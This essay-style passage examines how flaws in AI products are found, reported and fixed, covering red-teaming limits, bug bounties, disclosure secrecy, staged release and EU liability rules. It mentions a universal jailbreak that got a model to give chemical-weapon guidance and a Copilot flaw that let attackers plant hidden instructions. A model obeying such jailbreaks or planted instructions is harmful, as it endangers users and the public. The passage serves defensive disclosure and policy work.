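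A red team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place or run out of time. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. The results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attacks they try and whether the model can use its tools. Some researchers doubt that red-teaming can produce reproducible results.

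Many red teams concentrate on the model and neglect everything around it, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video service with an outdated component for handling video files. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file and perhaps reached internal systems without fooling the AI model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that products that combine several AI systems are especially difficult to red-team, because systems that behave safely in simple settings can fail in complex ones.

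Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that one harmful answer doesn't show how often the same prompt would produce another, why it worked or which other prompts would work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely compare this content with what people could do using an ordinary web search. A typical red-team report therefore lacks both the rate of harmful answers and the comparison needed to estimate net safety.

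After testing more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They argue for making attacks cost more than attackers stand to gain. That is a sensible goal for deliberate attacks, but it doesn't help with flaws that people trigger by accident, because those people aren't deciding whether an attack is worthwhile.

### From first harm to a working repair

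After a flaw first causes harm, somebody has to connect the harm to the product, report it to people who can act, reproduce the flaw, fix it and check the fix. Any of these steps can take months.

Even an alarming report may get no response. In October 2025, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to his article with Gleave on jailbreak disclosure.

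A developer that does respond may need several attempts to fix a flaw. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a different flaw in Copilot, which let an attacker slip it hidden instructions without the user clicking anything. Microsoft tried a fix in April, but The Decoder reports that new problems surfaced in May. The repair took five months, partly because the flaw was of a new kind and the right teams had to learn about it first, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft says that no customers were affected.

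To check a repair, engineers need to repeat the original trigger, try variations of it, and rerun the tests that the product used to pass, since a repair can create new problems. They also have to keep monitoring the product after release, as Waymo learned when its cars kept passing school buses after the first fix.

A flaw can keep causing harm until the repair works. If people encounter the trigger r times a day, each encounter causes an average harm of h, and the repair takes T days, then

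expected harm during the repair = r × h × T.

Suppose people trigger a chatbot's flaw 10 times a day, and one time in 100 somebody gets hurt. If the flaw takes 60 days to fix, there will be 10 × 0.01 × 60 = 6 injuries, compared with 3 if it takes 30 days. Halving the repair time halves the number of injuries, as long as the trigger rate stays the same.

The flaw also causes harm before anyone reports it. If the developer took 300 days to learn about it, it would cause 36 injuries in total with the slow repair and 33 with the fast one. In that case, finding the flaw sooner would help much more than repairing it faster.

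Disclosing a flaw before it is fixed can raise the trigger rate. Suppose a researcher posts the trigger online on the first day, which leads the developer to finish the repair in 30 days instead of 60. If copycats raise the number of triggers from 10 a day to 50, and each trigger causes 0.01 injuries on average, the expected number of injuries is 50 × 0.01 × 30 = 15, compared with 10 × 0.01 × 60 = 6 if the researcher had kept quiet. Publishing early would have reduced harm only if the trigger rate had less than doubled.

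Early disclosure is more likely to help when the flaw is one that nobody would trigger on purpose, such as a wrong dose of medicine. It warns people, so they may trigger the flaw less often, or it may do less harm each time.

### Where people can report a flaw

The available channels differ in what they cover and in who learns about the flaw:

| Channel | What it covers | Who learns about it | Main weakness |
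|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers' bounties** | Flaws that the developer has chosen to pay for | Often only the developer | The developer decides what counts and how serious it is |
| **FLARE-AI** | Flaws in AI products | A coordination centre and the affected developers, and later perhaps the public | Developers can ignore it |
| **Independent clearing house (proposed)** | Jailbreaks and similar vulnerabilities | All affected developers and governments, then the public | Nobody has set it up yet |
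| **NHTSA crash reports** | Crashes of automated vehicles | The regulator and, in part, the public | A dangerous mistake without a crash doesn't count |
| **EU AI Act incident reports** | Serious harm linked to certain AI systems | The authorities | Somebody has to suspect that the AI system was involved |

Bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* compares the terms of AI companies' bounties. OpenAI has offered $25,000, and Anthropic up to $35,000, for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer a set of dangerous biological questions. Both companies select the participants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws such as an AI system leaking a user's emails, but it doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content.

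OpenAI also has a broader safety bounty, mainly for cases where AI agents take harmful actions. The company asks that a reported flaw work at least 50% of the time. This keeps its staff from spending time on flukes, but a less reliable flaw can still help an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI does accept less reliable flaws with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

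FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues proposed, became available as a free tool in July 2026. It sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software vulnerabilities to the affected companies since 1988. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want to go further and create an independent clearing house for AI. It would accept reports all year, grade their severity by a common standard, alert every affected developer at once and let researchers publish after a limited delay. Participating developers would fund the rewards. It would hold many jailbreaks that still work, so attackers would have a strong reason to break into it.

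Mandatory reporting doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. NHTSA's order requires companies to report serious crashes of automated vehicles within five days, whatever the cause. But the order covers only crashes, so it wouldn't have revealed the school-bus flaw.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to report a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, when they establish a link with their system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after they become aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties should reveal some harm that companies would prefer to keep quiet, but not harm that nobody has connected with an AI system.

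### The dispute over secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep a jailbreak secret at first. Criminals could use it before the fix is ready, and the model's answers may be dangerous, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. Google also argues that public disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A developer could add that a fix may block only the reported wording, so publishing even a repaired jailbreak could help attackers find similar wordings that still work.

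Critics accept a delay before disclosure but object to indefinite secrecy. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. Gleave and Barton-Cooper complain that researchers may not even be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. They think the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Some researchers refuse to sign, and many post their jailbreaks on social media instead, which the secrecy was supposed to prevent.

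The developers' reasons justify withholding the exact prompts and the dangerous answers, perhaps for a long time, but not hiding how many serious jailbreaks a company has received or how long it took to fix them. Attackers can do little with those figures. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose roughly this division. Anthropic has gone further for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, so researchers who want to be paid still have to accept the stricter terms.

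### Whether finding flaws reduces harm

All these channels rest on the assumption that people are safer when somebody finds a flaw. The security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned this for ordinary software in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). When a company publishes a fix, attackers can work out what the flaw was and attack everyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. If researchers had left the flaw alone, attackers might never have found it.

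Let q be the chance that attackers would have found the hole themselves, H the harm they would then have done, and c the harm to people who are slow to install the fix. Finding and publishing the hole reduces harm if

q × H > c.

If attackers who found a hole themselves would break into 100 computers, and publishing the fix leads to 10 break-ins, the search is worthwhile only if q, the chance that attackers would find the hole, is above 10%. Rescorla thought q might be very low if software has a great many holes, because two people searching separately would rarely find the same one. He also found no clear evidence that years of searching had made the remaining holes scarcer.

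Later researchers were more optimistic. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), examined seven and a half years of vulnerability reports for the operating system OpenBSD. Reports of vulnerabilities in its oldest code became less frequent, which suggests that the supply runs down, though slowly. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), estimated that somebody else rediscovers 15–20% of vulnerabilities within a year. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), put the figure at about 5.7% a year for a private collection of vulnerabilities. Even this lower rate would add up to about a third over seven years. In the example, the total would pass the 10% threshold in about two years.

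The argument is weaker for AI models that run on a company's own servers. The company can repair the model for everyone at once. If it does this before publishing anything, hardly anyone is left exposed and c is close to zero. With an open-weight model, people can keep using old copies, so Rescorla's worry remains.

His point about supply may apply even more strongly to language models than to ordinary software. Gleave and Barton-Cooper mention research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. Removing one would barely inconvenience an attacker. But they say developers can sometimes use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, in which case each report is worth much more.

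Rescorla's argument hardly applies to flaws that people trigger by accident. For example, discovering that a car drives into closed lanes doesn't cause more lanes to close.

### Gradual release

Tests will miss some flaws, so developers can try to find them while few people are using the product. Bengio and colleagues list staged release as one way to reduce risk, because the developer has more options if something goes wrong before the full release.

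Suppose a flaw in a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 during the first month. If the company releases the chatbot to 10 million people at once, about 100 of them will be harmed. If it starts with 100,000 people, it should expect one case. There is a 37% chance of no cases, and the company might then expand to a million users and see about 10. If somebody notices that the chatbot caused the harm, the company can then stop and repair it, and roughly 90 people escape harm.

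The method works less well for rarer flaws, and it depends on who the first users are. Early users of a new chatbot may be unusually interested in technology and rarely use the chatbot in a crisis, so a flaw that affects people in distress could go undetected at every early stage. A small release also doesn't limit the harm if one user could do enormous damage. If a model could help with a biological weapon, one malicious person among the first 100,000 users may be enough to cause that damage.

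A more basic objection is that users bear the risk of a test that benefits the company. Volunteers in a clinical trial learn the risks and consent to them, and researchers monitor the volunteers and can stop the trial. The first users of an AI product may not know that they are part of an early test.

Any product that goes on sale has first users, though, and a gradual release exposes fewer of them to an undiscovered flaw than a sudden one. The objection is a better argument for treating early users more like trial volunteers than against gradual release. The company could tell them what it doesn't yet know, look actively for harm instead of waiting for complaints, and decide in advance what would make it stop the release. It could also promise to compensate anyone who gets hurt, which the law doesn't always require.

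### Paying for defects nobody could have discovered

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software such as AI systems, that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The harm can be physical injury, damage to property or medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for chatbots.

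By default, the manufacturer doesn't have to pay if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The injured person then bears the loss, perhaps with help from an insurer or a public health service. The directive lets member states make manufacturers pay even in these cases, within certain limits. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the previous directive.

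Courts applying this defence have to consider the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't use it just by showing that it never looked for the flaw. The relevant period includes any time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, for example because the company still supplies updates. If a new testing method makes the flaw discoverable during that time, the company probably loses the defence. Courts will also have to decide what "discoverable" means for language models, because people know that these models contain hidden flaws, but perhaps nobody could have found the particular one that caused the harm.

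The rule gives companies a good reason to use every existing test but less reason to invent new ones. Suppose €1 million of research has a 10% chance of producing a test that would reveal a flaw in time to prevent €30 million of harm. On average, the research would prevent €3 million of harm, so it is worth doing. But if no existing method could reveal the flaw, the company wouldn't have to pay for the harm and would save €1 million by skipping the research. If it had to pay for the harm anyway, doing the research would save it a net €2 million on average.

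Making companies liable for all the harm their products cause might lead them to hold back a product that makes people safer overall, because they would not be paid for most of the harm it prevents.

Legal scholars cited by Gleave and Barton-Cooper warn that liability can also discourage developers from documenting their models' risks, because the documents could help people who sue them for negligence. The directive weakens this effect, since the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But a company can't disclose a record it never made, so it may still prefer not to investigate a worrying report.
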